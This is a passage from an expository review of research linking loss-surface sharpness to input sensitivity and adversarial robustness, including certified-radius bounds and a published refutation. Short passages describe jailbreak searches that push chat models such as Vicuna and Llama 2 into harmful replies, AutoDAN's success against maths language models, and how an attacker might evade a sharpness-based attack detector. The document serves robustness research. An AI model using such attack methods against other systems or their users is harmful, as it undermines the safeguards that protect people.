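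Network size can also change sharpness and input sensitivity together. Gamba and colleagues trained convolutional and residual networks of many widths on CIFAR images, in some cases with up to 20% of the labels randomised. As the networks became wider, the trace of the Hessian and the input gradient of the loss both rose until the networks were just large enough to classify every training image correctly, then fell as width increased further. This supports a correlation between sharpness and input sensitivity, but width may have affected each separately.

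The exact formula for the trace holds for the squared loss, but most classifiers use cross-entropy. With cross-entropy, greater confidence alone can make a minimum look flat, as it did for adaptive sharpness. When MacDonald and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with cross-entropy and no weight decay, its sharpness nearly vanished, but its input–output Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs) remained relatively large. Weight decay led to a sharper minimum but a smaller Jacobian, the opposite of what the simple claim predicts.

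With weight decay, larger learning rates usually reduced both sharpness and the size of the Jacobian, as Ma and Ying had found. MacDonald and colleagues also tried softening the labels, altering the training images, and mixup, which trains on blended pairs of images. All three reduced the Jacobian's size, at least at first, but not the sharpness, so a network can become less sensitive to its inputs without moving to a flatter minimum. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which directly penalises a high loss at nearby weights, was the only other method that reduced both.

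### Earlier evidence on input sensitivity

Novak, Bahri and colleagues had already studied sensitivity on a much larger scale in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018), although they did not measure sharpness. They trained thousands of fully connected networks on four image datasets, and their main comparisons used only networks that fitted all or nearly all of the training data. For each network, they averaged the size of the Jacobian of the class probabilities over the test images. Networks with smaller Jacobians had a smaller gap between training and test accuracy on all four datasets.

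They also compared pairs of networks that differed in one setting. Both the Jacobian and the generalisation gap were smaller with correct labels, altered copies of the training images, ReLU units and small batches. The batch size result fits the argument that SGD finds less sensitive networks, but the full-batch networks also used a different optimisation algorithm, so batch size may not explain all of the difference. On MNIST, they also moved the input along an ellipse through three training images and found that the Jacobian shrank sharply near each one, so the network is unusually insensitive at the training points, where the bound applies.

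Novak and colleagues distinguished this kind of sensitivity from adversarial robustness. The squared size of the Jacobian gives the average effect of small random noise, which can be far smaller than the effect of a change an attacker chooses.

A small Jacobian doesn't mean the answer is correct. Some misclassified test images had Jacobians many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified ones. The derivative of the correct class's probability p is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but about 0.0001 when p is 0.0001. When the network is confidently wrong, its probabilities therefore hardly respond to a small change in the input.

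## How much robustness does a flat minimum guarantee?

The first-layer bounds limit an average over the training images, but a guarantee against attack has to hold for each image. Walter and colleagues looked for such a guarantee in the last layer. They treat the earlier layers as a feature extractor, which turns an image x into a list of m numbers, its features φ(x). The last layer multiplies the features by a weight matrix W, with one row per class, to produce the logits, and the softmax turns these into probabilities. The curvature of the loss with respect to W has a simple exact formula for every image.

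### The sharpness of the last layer

Walter and colleagues measure relative sharpness,

κ = ‖W‖² × the trace of the loss Hessian over W,

where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights. This factor corrects for the rescaling of layers. In the two-weight network f(x) = a·b·x, the last layer is b, the curvature with respect to b is a², and κ is a²b². It equals 1 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), although the ordinary trace differs fiftyfold.

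The measure simplifies an earlier one from *Relative Flatness and Generalization* and is an upper bound on it. The earlier measure weights each block of the Hessian by the inner product of the matching rows of W. Across 110 minima of a small CIFAR-10 network, it followed the gap between training and test performance more closely than the plain trace of the Hessian or the Fisher-Rao norm did.

With cross-entropy, the derivative of the loss with respect to row j of W is (pⱼ − yⱼ)φ(x), where pⱼ is the probability of class j and yⱼ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Differentiating again removes yⱼ, because the label doesn't depend on the weights. For a single image, this leaves

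κ = ‖W‖² · Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) · ‖φ(x)‖².

The middle factor depends only on the network's confidence. With two classes it is 2p(1 − p):

| Probability of the correct class | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.0020 | 0.001 |
| 0.99 | 0.0198 | 0.010 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 2.303 |
| 0.001 | 0.0020 | 6.908 |

If the weights and features keep their size, raising the probability of the correct class from 0.9 to 0.999 makes the loss surface ninety times as flat. The surface is just as flat when the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.001 as when it gives 0.999, because the formula for flatness doesn't depend on which label is correct.

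Walter and colleagues argue that in ReLU networks, it is enough to study the last layer. Each hidden layer's block of the Hessian gets its curvature from the output, so if the output's curvature vanishes, the curvature in every block does too. This argument doesn't apply to transformers, because their attention layers can add curvature of their own.

### From a changed image to a bound on the loss

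The bound starts by assuming that the feature extractor is L-Lipschitz, which means that moving the image by a distance δ moves its features by at most Lδ. If the features have a length of at least r, they move by at most a fraction Δ = Lδ/r of their length. We can write any such move as ΔAφ(x), where A is an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection). Since

W(φ + ΔAφ) = (W + ΔWA)φ,

the network responds exactly as if the features had stayed the same and the weights had changed by ΔWA. The first-layer argument traded image changes for weight changes in the same way.

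A Taylor expansion over the weights then limits the change in the loss on that image to

Δ‖W‖‖∇_W ℓ‖ + ½Δ²κ + a cubic remainder,

where ∇_W ℓ is the gradient of the image's own loss with respect to W. Walter and colleagues drop the first term on the grounds that the network is at a minimum. For k classes, the loss can then rise by at most

δ²L²κ/(2r²) + δ³kmL⁶/(24r³).

Choosing a tolerance for the loss and solving for δ gives a certified radius within which the loss supposedly can't rise by more than the tolerance.

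Lower sharpness increases this radius only up to a point, because the cubic term doesn't contain κ. For example, a network without bias terms might have ten classes and 512 features. A tolerance of 0.68 would keep an image with a loss of 0.01 below log 2, and therefore correctly classified. Walter and colleagues assume that images have a length of at most 1, and r can't exceed L in this network. Even at κ = 0, the radius is then at most about 0.15/L. A budget of 8/255 per pixel value can move an image by about 6% of its length, as calculated earlier, so the formula could cover this budget only if L were below about 2.3. Walter and colleagues expect L to be large in realistic networks, and they don't present the bound as a tight practical guarantee.

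### Flattening a network without moving its boundary

To vary sharpness without retraining, Walter and colleagues multiplied the last layer's weights by a factor s between 0.25 and 50. They tested four architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as the main case. They attacked each scaled network in 25 steps, moving the image by 0.001 per step, and measured the loss along the way. This attack is very weak because it moves an image by at most 0.025, whereas changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it by 1.74, about seventy times as far. The unscaled network still classified 90.33% of the test images correctly after the attack.

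In a representative example, the loss rose steadily from the first step at s = 0.5, but at s = 50 it stayed almost constant before rising sharply. Walter and colleagues call the flat stretch a basin. Its width varied between images and tended to be greater for those with lower sharpness at the start, although this correlation was weaker on CIFAR-100. Across the test images, larger values of s brought the total rise in loss close to zero.

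This looks like greater robustness, but rescaling the logits changes no predicted label, so the scaled networks have exactly the same adversarial examples as the original. With two classes, the loss is log(1 + e^(−sM)), where M is the correct class's lead before scaling. As an attack reduces the lead, the loss changes as follows:

| Lead M | Loss at s = 0.5 | Loss at s = 1 | Loss at s = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
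| 2 | 0.31 | 0.13 | almost 0 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.31 | almost 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.007 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| −0.1 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 5.01 |
| −1 | 0.97 | 1.31 | 50 |

All three losses equal log 2 at the decision boundary, where the lead is zero. The basin at s = 50 ends there, and more flattening cannot extend it. At a fixed point on the boundary, the confidence term is 0.5 at every s while ‖W‖² grows with s², so relative sharpness is 2,500 times as high at s = 50 as at s = 1.

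Scaling up flattens the surface only around images on which the network is already fairly confident. With two classes, relative sharpness rises with the scale factor s until the scaled lead reaches about 2.4, which corresponds to a probability of 0.92, and then falls. Relative sharpness around an image with a lead of 0.1 grows about 79-fold when s goes from 1 to 10.

Walter and colleagues repeated the experiment on an adversarially trained ResNet-18, using an attack with twenty times the range. Its basins were about twenty times as wide as the ordinary network's. But the trace of its Hessian was, if anything, slightly higher (about 1.0 compared with 0.6), which they attribute to its lower confidence. A network can therefore be more robust without being flatter at the images themselves.

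Large scaling factors can also cause gradient masking. With a budget of 8/255, ten-step PGD reduced the ResNet-18's accuracy to 0% at s = 1, but at s = 100 accuracy stayed at 93%, the same as without an attack. The adversarial examples found at s = 1 fooled the scaled networks every time. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) describes the same effect in a published CIFAR-10 model whose gradient was zero in almost every entry until the evaluators rescaled the logits.

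### Flat regions where the network is wrong

The closed form also predicts that as an attack continues past the boundary, sharpness will peak where the network is least certain, then fall as the network becomes confident in the wrong class. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2024) had already observed this pattern in *The Uncanny Valley*. They attacked the same four architectures with ten steps of PGD at 8/255 and computed relative sharpness at each intermediate image. On CIFAR-10, sharpness rose until about the third step, around when the label changed, then fell almost to zero while the loss continued to rise. They call the flat region beyond the boundary an uncanny valley. On CIFAR-100, the clean images already lay in fairly sharp regions, but the attack again ended in a very flat one.

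Low sharpness at an image is therefore no evidence that the network's answer is correct. If the region around an adversarial example is flat, the network will misclassify most nearby images too, so the flatness is not a sign that the attack only just succeeded.

Adversarial training moved the flat regions further from the original inputs. The 2024 study trained networks with perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 8/255 and attacked them with 20 steps at 12/255. Networks trained with the smallest budgets behaved much like ordinary ones, except that sharpness peaked later in the attack. For networks trained with budgets above 5/255, the attack stayed in sharp regions throughout. A 50-step attack at 24/255, three times the usual budget, reached flat regions for these networks too.

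The results for language models are weaker. Walter and colleagues attacked three chat models with about 7 billion parameters each, searching for prompts that would make the model begin a harmful reply with a specified phrase. On average, sharpness in Vicuna rose and then slowly fell during the attacks. The pattern was less pronounced in Guanaco, and Llama 2 stayed in comparatively sharp regions. Some individual attacks on each model still showed the rise and fall. Walter and colleagues suspect that stronger attacks would reach flatter regions, but they didn't test this.

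Adversarial examples and clean images often differ in sharpness, so sharpness might help to detect attacks. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, a single sharpness threshold separated clean from adversarial images with 92% accuracy. An attacker who knew about the threshold could probably evade it. Sharpness falls from its peak at the boundary to near zero in the valley, and some of the levels in between may match those of clean images. The attacker could stop at one of these levels, where the label is already wrong.

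### The missing slope

In September 2026, Opazo showed that the certified radius is wrong because it omits the slope term, Δ‖W‖‖∇_W ℓ‖. Individual examples can still have nonzero gradients at a minimum of the average loss. With cross-entropy, these gradients can't be zero at any finite weights, unless the features are all zero. Each gradient contains the factor pⱼ − yⱼ, which vanishes only if the correct class has a probability of exactly 1, and the softmax never reaches that.

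A theorem in *Relative Flatness and Generalization* shows that, at a minimum, rotating the features at random and adding a small multiple Δ of the result raises the loss by about Δ²/(2m) times the original relative flatness, averaged over the whole dataset and all rotations. The first-order changes in loss cancel in this average, but they do not cancel when an attacker chooses the worst direction for each image separately.

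Opazo's example with three training points at x = 1 shows how large the error can be. When a class-1 point moves to x = 0.99, the published expression limits the rise in its loss to 0.000011, but the true rise is 0.00232, more than 210 times as large. The ratio grows as the step gets smaller, because the true rise shrinks in proportion to the step while the expression shrinks roughly with the square of the step. For a step of 0.001, the ratio is over 2,000.

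For a loss tolerance of 0.0001, the published expression gives a certified radius of 0.0299. The step of 0.01 is well inside that radius but raises the loss by 23 times the tolerance. The inputs in this example are also its features, so the error can't come from a poor estimate of L.

A counterexample with one input and three data points might be unrepresentative, so Opazo also tested trained networks. He paired each of five CIFAR-10 ResNets with the same 2,048 test images, giving 10,240 model–image pairs. For each pair, he moved the image's features in the direction that raised the loss fastest and compared the rise in loss with the curvature term ½Δ²κ. The last column of the table refers to a repaired bound that keeps the slope.

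| Size of the move, relative to the features' length | Pairs in which the rise exceeded the curvature term | Slope term ÷ curvature term (median) | Repaired bound ÷ actual rise (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 100% | 1,060 | 1.04 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 10.6 | 4.9 |
| 0.003 | 100% | 3.5 | 12.6 |
| 0.01 | 98.3% | 1.06 | 38.0 |

For a tolerance of 0.1, the radius calculated from curvature alone was too large for 24.43% of the pairs, so ignoring the slope matters in real networks.

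The test is still less direct than an attack on images, because Opazo moved the features themselves, and a small change to the image may not move them in the same way. The comparison also leaves out the published cubic term, which might have covered some of the larger rises if L was high. Adding that term can't make the bound hold in general, though, because for a small enough step a linear term is larger than any quadratic and cubic terms combined.

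### One network, many certified radii

A second problem concerns κ itself. Adding the same list of numbers to every row of W shifts all the logits by the same amount, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. But it changes ‖W‖², and therefore the simplified relative sharpness.

In the three-point example, the weights for the two classes are 0 and log 2. Adding 10 to both makes κ about 446 times as large and reduces the published radius from 0.0299 to about 0.0014. This radius is still too large, because moving the point that far raises its loss by about 0.0003, three times the tolerance. A large enough shift would make the radius small enough to be valid, but only by accident.

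Opazo treats this as a separate fault from the missing slope. A radius that depends on the choice of weights can still be a correct lower limit for every choice, but it isn't a property of the classifier. Subtracting the average row from every row of W removes this dependence and gives the smallest κ of any equivalent set of weights. Such shifts don't change the original relative flatness, so only the simplified version needs centring.

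The effect was modest in the ResNets that Opazo trained. Without any artificial shift, κ started 10–12% above its centred value, and weight decay brought it closer to that value during training. But Opazo proved that setting one class's weights to zero, a common convention for classifiers, doubles κ on average over the choice of class.

The choice of weights also matters when training uses κ as part of its objective. Opazo compared pairs of networks that had identical outputs, but with one network's weights shifted to make its κ a hundred times as large. He then gave both networks a single training update. For all five CIFAR-10 ResNets that he trained end to end, at least one predicted probability then differed by 0.99 or more between the two networks. When he used the centred version of κ instead, the two networks still agreed almost exactly after the update.

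### What the repaired bound guarantees

Opazo's repair keeps the slope and replaces κ with a limit on curvature that holds everywhere. If the features move by d, the loss rises by at most

‖d‖‖g‖ + D²‖d‖²/8,

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features and D is the largest distance between any two rows of W. Adding the same numbers to every row changes neither.

The second term comes from an upper limit on variance. Each class's row of W has a component along any given direction in feature space. The curvature of the loss in that direction is the variance of this component when a class is drawn at random using the network's own probabilities. The components span a range of at most D, and a variance can't exceed a quarter of the squared range, so the curvature is at most D²/4. The factor of 1/2 in the Taylor expansion reduces this to D²/8. Because the limit on curvature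 applies at every point, the bound needs no cubic remainder and doesn't require the network to be at a minimum.

For a loss tolerance ε, the certified radius in feature space is

2ε / (‖g‖ + √(‖g‖² + D²ε/2)).

In the three-point example, ‖g‖ is 0.231 and D is log 2. With ε = 0.0001, the repaired radius is about 0.00043. The published radius, 0.0299, was almost seventy times too large. The repaired radius is close to the best possible because the slope accounts for nearly all of the rise at such short distances. On the trained networks, the bound held in all 71,680 measurements, but it was much looser for larger moves. When the features moved by 1% of their length, the bound was a median of 38 times the actual rise.

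The repaired bound uses the slope at the image and the largest curvature that the last layer could produce anywhere, but no measure of flatness at the image. Flattening the loss surface by scaling up the logits can therefore weaken the guarantee. Suppose there are two classes, D = 1, and the correct class has a probability of 0.99. Its logit leads by log 99, or 4.6, so the decision boundary is 4.6 away in feature space. The bound guarantees that the loss stays below log 2, and so the answer stays correct, up to a distance of 2.3. Multiplying W by 50 leaves the boundary where it was and makes the surface around the image almost perfectly flat, but it also raises D to 50 and reduces the guaranteed distance to 0.047.

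For the last layer alone, dividing the lead by D gives the exact distance, which is 4.6 in this example at either scale, without using curvature. Converting a distance in feature space into one in pixels is harder because it means dividing by L, and Walter and colleagues noted in 2024 that computing L exactly is NP-hard. Upper limits on L are easier to obtain but can be extremely loose, as they were for AlexNet.

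### Which findings survive?

Opazo's refutation does not affect the closed form for relative sharpness, which is exact algebra for the last layer. It also does not affect the three-term bound on the loss, because that bound includes the slope. But the step from that bound to a certified radius based on curvature alone fails, and so does the proof that a flat minimum guarantees local robustness of a calculable size.

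In experiments that don't depend on the certificate, Walter and colleagues observed basins with abrupt edges, and wider basins around flatter images. But the closed form suggests a simpler explanation than protection by flatness. A confident network usually has a large lead, which both flattens the surface at the image and places the boundary further away. Scaling the logits separates the two effects, because it changes the flatness without moving the boundary.

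Flat regions where the network is confidently wrong also remain, which is evidence against using flatness as a sign of safety. Relative sharpness multiplies the stability of the features by the confidence of the classifier, and Walter and colleagues conclude that a useful measure would have to separate the two.

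## Are networks at sharper minima easier to fool in practice?

Scaling a network's logits changes its sharpness without changing its adversarial examples. In practice, though, networks usually also differ in data, training method and architecture, and among such networks the sharper ones might still be easier to fool. Several studies have measured both robustness and the sharpness of the ordinary loss. Their results conflict, and in most of the studies something besides sharpness could explain the difference in robustness.

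### Small training sets and fine-tuned networks

Liu and colleagues tested whether training on fewer, more valuable images makes networks less secure. They ranked training images by KNN-Shapley value, which estimates how much each image helps a simple classifier that copies the labels of similar images. They then trained one network on a small set of the highest-ranked images and another on a larger set of the lowest-ranked ones, choosing the set sizes so that both networks reached about the same test accuracy. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 reached 47.97% with 1,180 high-value images and 48.07% with 5,000 low-value images.

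They measured sharpness by taking five gradient-ascent steps on the weights for each batch of test images and averaging the rise in loss. They measured robustness by running 40 PGD steps of 0.4/255 within a limit of 8/255 and counting how many of the 40 successive images the network still classified correctly. Each table cell gives the low-value set first and the high-value set second. Swin is a vision transformer, and PubFig83 is a set of face photographs.

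| Dataset and network | Training images | Sharpness | PGD steps survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 5,000 / 1,180 | 0.041 / 0.059 | 3.85 / 1.33 |
| CIFAR-10, Swin | 5,000 / 700 | 0.017 / 0.019 | 0.70 / 0.18 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | 50,000 / 12,000 | 0.055 / 0.060 | 20.89 / 10.46 |
| PubFig83, ResNet-18 | 4,000 / 1,950 | 0.123 / 0.148 | 2.34 / 1.30 |

They also compared pre-trained networks fine-tuned on small sets with networks trained from scratch on larger sets. In the CIFAR-10 pair described earlier, which survived 1.00 and 3.58 steps, the fine-tuned network was about four times as sharp as the other. Their clean accuracies were almost equal, at 67.88% and 67.71%.

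The networks were matched on clean accuracy, so the fragile ones were not fragile because they were worse at the task. But the gap in sharpness was much smaller than the gap in robustness. On TinyImageNet, the high-value network was less than 10% sharper but was fooled in half as many steps. For the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the gap in sharpness was 0.018, with a standard deviation of about 0.014 across three runs of each network, while the gap in robustness was far larger than its variation between runs.

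The training sets could explain both gaps. Liu and colleagues think high-value images are mostly easy, representative examples, so a training set made up of them contains few of the harder variations within each class. A network trained on such a set may then place its decision boundary too close to many images and end up at a sharper minimum. When they trained on larger high-value sets from CIFAR-10, the number of steps survived rose from 10.03 with 20,000 images to 17.60 with 40,000, and sharpness fell from 0.031 to 0.027.

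The training runs differed in other ways too. The CIFAR-10 networks all trained for 300 passes through their data, so the ResNet-18 trained on 1,180 images had about a quarter as many updates as the one trained on 5,000. Weight decay therefore had less time to shrink its weights, and because the sharpness measure uses steps of a fixed size, a difference in weight size could have affected the comparison. The fine-tuned networks started with a tenth of the learning rate used for training from scratch, and lower learning rates usually lead to sharper minima.

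Another possible explanation is that the high-value networks are sharper partly because they are more confident in their wrong answers. Every network in the table misclassifies more than half of the test images on which Liu and colleagues measured sharpness. Doubling a network's logits roughly doubles its loss on an image that it confidently misclassifies, and makes that loss steeper with respect to most of the weights, without changing any adversarial example. The high-value networks were more overconfident in all four pairs.

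The flatter network was more fragile in one comparison, though the two networks were not matched for clean accuracy. On PubFig83, a network trained on the 3,000 highest-value images had a sharpness of 0.130 and survived 1.27 steps, while one trained on all 6,970 images had a sharpness of 0.155 and survived 3.32 steps.

The robustness scores need some caution. On TinyImageNet, a network trained in the ordinary way on all the data survived 36.93 of the 40 steps. That is surprisingly high for a budget of 8/255, and the attack, which used the gradient of the cross-entropy, may have been too weak.

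Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in three language models for mathematics, each with 7 billion parameters. One had conventional alignment training, while the other two went straight from a base model to simplified reinforcement learning. On a set of school maths problems, the sharpness was 0.06 for the first and 0.91 and 0.56 for the others. AutoDAN, an attack that searches for prompts that make a model comply with harmful requests, succeeded 91.92% of the time against the first and 100% and 99.04% of the time against the others. It needed an average of 4.32 search steps against the first and about half a step against the others. However, the models were also trained differently, and conventional alignment may teach a model to refuse harmful requests regardless of its sharpness.

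### Data augmentation and flat minima

Yoo and Yoon argue that data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the images, makes networks more robust by leading them to flat minima. If the altered copies fill a small ball around each image, a network that fits them all has a low loss throughout that ball. Yoo and Yoon's correspondence between input changes and weight changes then implies a low loss in a region around the weights. This argument derives flatness from low sensitivity to the input, so augmentation could produce both without flatness making the network robust.

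They tested five kinds of augmentation. AugMix and PixMix blend several images, RandAugment applies automatically chosen alterations, and DeepAugment and StyleAug use other networks to redraw the image. The table shows results for a WideResNet on CIFAR-10. The second column gives the average loss after adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the weights, so a lower value means a flatter minimum. The attack in the fourth column was limited to changes with a total length of at most 0.5. The fifth column gives the robust accuracy divided by the clean accuracy.

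| Training | Loss with noisy weights | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, length 0.5 | Share of correct answers that survive | Robust accuracy, 8/255 per pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.01 | 90.3% | 22.3% | 24.7% | 1.5% |
| AugMix | 0.52 | 95.6% | 29.3% | 30.7% | 0.4% |
| RandAugment | 0.46 | 95.8% | 23.7% | 24.7% | 0.1% |
| PixMix | 0.37 | 95.8% | 34.8% | 36.3% | 0.5% |
| DeepAugment | 0.71 | 80.9% | 8.9% | 11.0% | 0.0% |
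| StyleAug | 1.14 | 90.6% | 8.9% | 9.8% | 0.0% |

AugMix and PixMix gave flatter minima and better robustness to the attack that limited the perturbation's length. RandAugment also gave a much flatter minimum than ordinary training, but its small gain in robust accuracy came entirely from better clean accuracy. The attack was weaker than its budget suggests, because 20 steps of length 0.0125 can move an image at most 0.25 from the attack's starting point.

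Under the per-pixel attack, every network was almost always wrong, and all five augmented networks did slightly worse than the ordinary one. Under the weaker attack, the DeepAugment network is also a counterexample to the idea that flatter networks are harder to fool. It was flatter than the ordinary network on two of three measures, and the flattest of all six on one of them, but it had well under half the ordinary network's robust accuracy.

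The pattern reversed on TinyImageNet. AugMix, RandAugment and PixMix gave flatter minima on all three measures, but their robust accuracies at a length of 0.25 were 38.9%, 41.1% and 36.4%, compared with 42.1% for ordinary training. Yoo and Yoon regard their results as strong support for the link between augmentation and robustness, but the clearest gains came on images with common corruptions such as fog, blur and noise. PixMix reduced the error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 30.5% to 10.6%, while its error under the per-pixel attack stayed above 99%.

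### Sharper minima with better resistance to corruption

In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about corruptions. They trained residual networks, VGGs and vision transformers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, with ten runs per setting. Corresponding runs in each comparison used the same initial weights and data order. They varied weight decay, augmentation by rotation and cropping, and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM).

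The next table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Higher values of both the Fisher-Rao norm and the original relative flatness measure mean a sharper minimum.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Fisher-Rao norm | Relative flatness measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.0% | 58.6% | 0.032 | 35 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 58.6% | 0.065 | 60 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 66.3% | 0.107 | 75 |
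| Augmentation | 88.6% | 68.8% | 3.94 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 71.4% | 5.57 | 4,971 |

The baseline had the flattest minimum and tied with weight decay for the worst accuracy on corrupted images. A third measure, the average change in loss after small steps away from the final weights, was also higher in all the other rows than in the baseline row. Weight decay made the minimum sharper on all three measures without improving accuracy on corrupted images, so the results do not suggest that sharpness itself helps.

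These corruptions include impulse noise, JPEG compression and changes in contrast. They are not adversarial, because they are not chosen to fool a particular network. Mason-Williams and colleagues say their test measures average-case robustness. As the PixMix results show, a network can improve greatly on this test and still fail almost completely under attack.

Even for corruptions, the gain depends on how one measures it. Corruption lowered the baseline's accuracy by 13.4 percentage points and the augmented network's by 19.8. The augmented network was still more accurate on corrupted images because its clean accuracy was much higher.

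Confidence may explain much of the difference in sharpness, because both measures in the table fall towards zero as a network becomes more confident in correct answers. The baseline classified all its training images correctly, with an average loss of about 0.0001. The augmented network's training accuracy was about 99.0%, and with SAM added it was 97.7%. On the relative flatness measure, the augmented network was about 84 times as sharp as the baseline, a difference that confidence alone could produce. On TinyImageNet, the augmented network reached only about 71% training accuracy, so it was not close to a minimum that fits the data.

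Varying the radius within which SAM penalises a high loss did not reveal a steady trend between sharpness and accuracy on corrupted images either. At the smallest radius, 0.0025, the network was flatter than the baseline and had 60.1% accuracy. At 0.25 it was far sharper and had 68.5% accuracy. At 0.5 its Fisher-Rao norm was higher still, but its accuracy fell to 52.8%.

Mason-Williams and colleagues think sharpness reflects how complicated a function the network has to learn. To test this, they trained small networks to separate points on two circles, one inside the other. As they moved the circles closer together, both sharpness measures rose, although every network still classified all the test points correctly. Moving the circles together also makes adversarial examples unavoidable at smaller perturbation sizes. If the outer circle has radius 1 and the inner circle has radius 0.9, the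 gap is 0.1, so for any two points facing each other across it, at least one lies within 0.05 of the decision boundary. Sharpness and fragility increase together here because both depend on how close the circles are.

### Training on a fixed set of adversarial examples

In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Through Loss Landscape Geometries*, Prabhu, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 and made one adversarial example from each training image. They then fine-tuned the network for 200 passes on an equal mixture of original and altered images. They did this separately for FGSM, PGD and stAdv, an attack that slightly shifts pixels' positions instead of directly changing their values. They made the examples only once, so this was adversarial augmentation rather than adversarial training with fresh examples.

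| Accuracy on | Original network | Fine-tuned on FGSM examples | Fine-tuned on PGD examples | Fine-tuned on stAdv examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 92.64% | 90.11% | 87.34% | 91.05% |
| Images attacked with FGSM | 16.88% | 75.23% | 60.52% | 55.84% |
| Images attacked with PGD | 0.0% | 12.11% | 51.20% | 52.98% |
| Images attacked with stAdv | 0.0% | 0.0% | 13.85% | 25.49% |

In filter-normalised plots of the loss over the weights, the original network had the smoothest surface but no robustness to PGD or stAdv attacks. This went against the study's expectation that more robust networks would have flatter surfaces. Of the three augmented networks, the one fine-tuned on FGSM examples had the sharpest surface, followed by the one fine-tuned on PGD examples and then the stAdv one. Within this group, the networks with smoother-looking surfaces did resist both PGD and stAdv better.

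Prabhu and colleagues judged the surfaces by eye and reported no numerical sharpness. Such judgements can mislead. Mason-Williams and colleagues found plots in which regularised networks seemed to sit in wider basins even though their measured sharpness had increased. Prabhu and colleagues also do not make clear whether the plotted loss included the adversarial images, which would change what the plots compare. They warn that fine-tuning a trained network may itself produce a rougher surface than adversarial training from scratch. Yu and colleagues, for instance, plotted ordinary and adversarially trained networks and found similar weight surfaces.

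### How a correlation can reverse

A correlation between sharpness and robustness can hold within each training recipe but reverse when researchers pool the results from different recipes. This table uses invented numbers to show how.

| Learning rate | Sharpness, no augmentation | Robust accuracy, no augmentation | Sharpness, augmentation | Robust accuracy, augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 30% | 4 | 50% |
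| Medium | 2 | 25% | 5 | 45% |
| Low | 3 | 20% | 6 | 40% |

Within each recipe, sharper networks are less robust, with a correlation of −1 between sharpness and robust accuracy. But augmentation raises both, so across all six networks the correlation is +0.63. Varying the learning rate within one recipe would therefore make sharp minima look fragile, while comparing the two recipes would make them look robust. Neither comparison could show whether sharpness itself had any effect, because the learning rate or the augmentation might have changed robustness in some other way.

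Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, and Mason-Williams and colleagues warn that it can affect any comparison across architectures or training settings. Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results contain a small example. For both ResNet-18 and Swin, the network trained on high-value images was sharper and less robust than its partner. But both Swin networks were flatter than both ResNets, yet withstood fewer PGD steps.

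Andriushchenko and colleagues found a similar discrepancy in a much larger experiment, although they compared sharpness with test error instead of robustness to attacks. They trained 200 ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, varying the learning rate, SAM radius, augmentation and use of mixup, and kept those with at most 1% training error. Among networks with the same augmentation and mixup settings, adaptive sharpness correlated strongly with test error. When they pooled the groups, the rank correlation was only 0.30 for one version of the measure and −0.36 for another. The pattern was even less clear on corrupted images. For 200 vision transformers trained in the same way, there was no strong positive correlation even within groups.

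Andriushchenko and colleagues argue that sharpness often tracks the learning rate. When a ResNet trains from scratch, the higher learning rates that flatten its minimum often improve test accuracy. But among 72 versions of CLIP, a model pre-trained on a very large set of images, that were fine-tuned on ImageNet, the sharper ones did better on sketches and other unfamiliar images. The researchers attribute this to low learning rates, which preserve more of what CLIP learned in pre-training.

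The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. Andriushchenko and colleagues studied a linear model f(x) = β·x in which each coefficient is a product of two weights, βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. At an exact fit, with uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, they chose a scaling of the weights for which average-case adaptive sharpness is proportional to the sum of the |βᵢ|, while the worst-case version is proportional to the largest |βᵢ|. Compare two such models:

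| Coefficients β | Sum (average-case sharpness) | Largest (worst-case sharpness) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

An attacker who can change every input by up to ε can change the output by up to ε times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. The second model is therefore about 54% more sensitive to this attack, although its worst-case sharpness is half that of the first. If the limit applies to the total of all the changes instead, the attacker does best by changing only the input with the largest coefficient. The first model is then twice as sensitive, so worst-case sharpness ranks the two correctly.

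## What does adversarial training do to the loss surface?

Adversarial training minimises the robust loss. For n training examples, this is

R(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ max L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ),

where each maximum is over all changes δᵢ within the budget. The inner maximum has no exact formula for a deep network, so each update approximates it, usually with seven to ten PGD steps on a batch of images. Training then takes one gradient step on the weights to lower the loss on those altered images.

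If the average worst-case loss R is low, the loss stays low for every perturbation within the budget around most training images, so adversarial training directly flattens the loss as a function of the input. But nothing in the objective limits how fast R rises when the weights change, and taking the maximum over perturbations can make that rise steeper.

### Kinks in the robust loss

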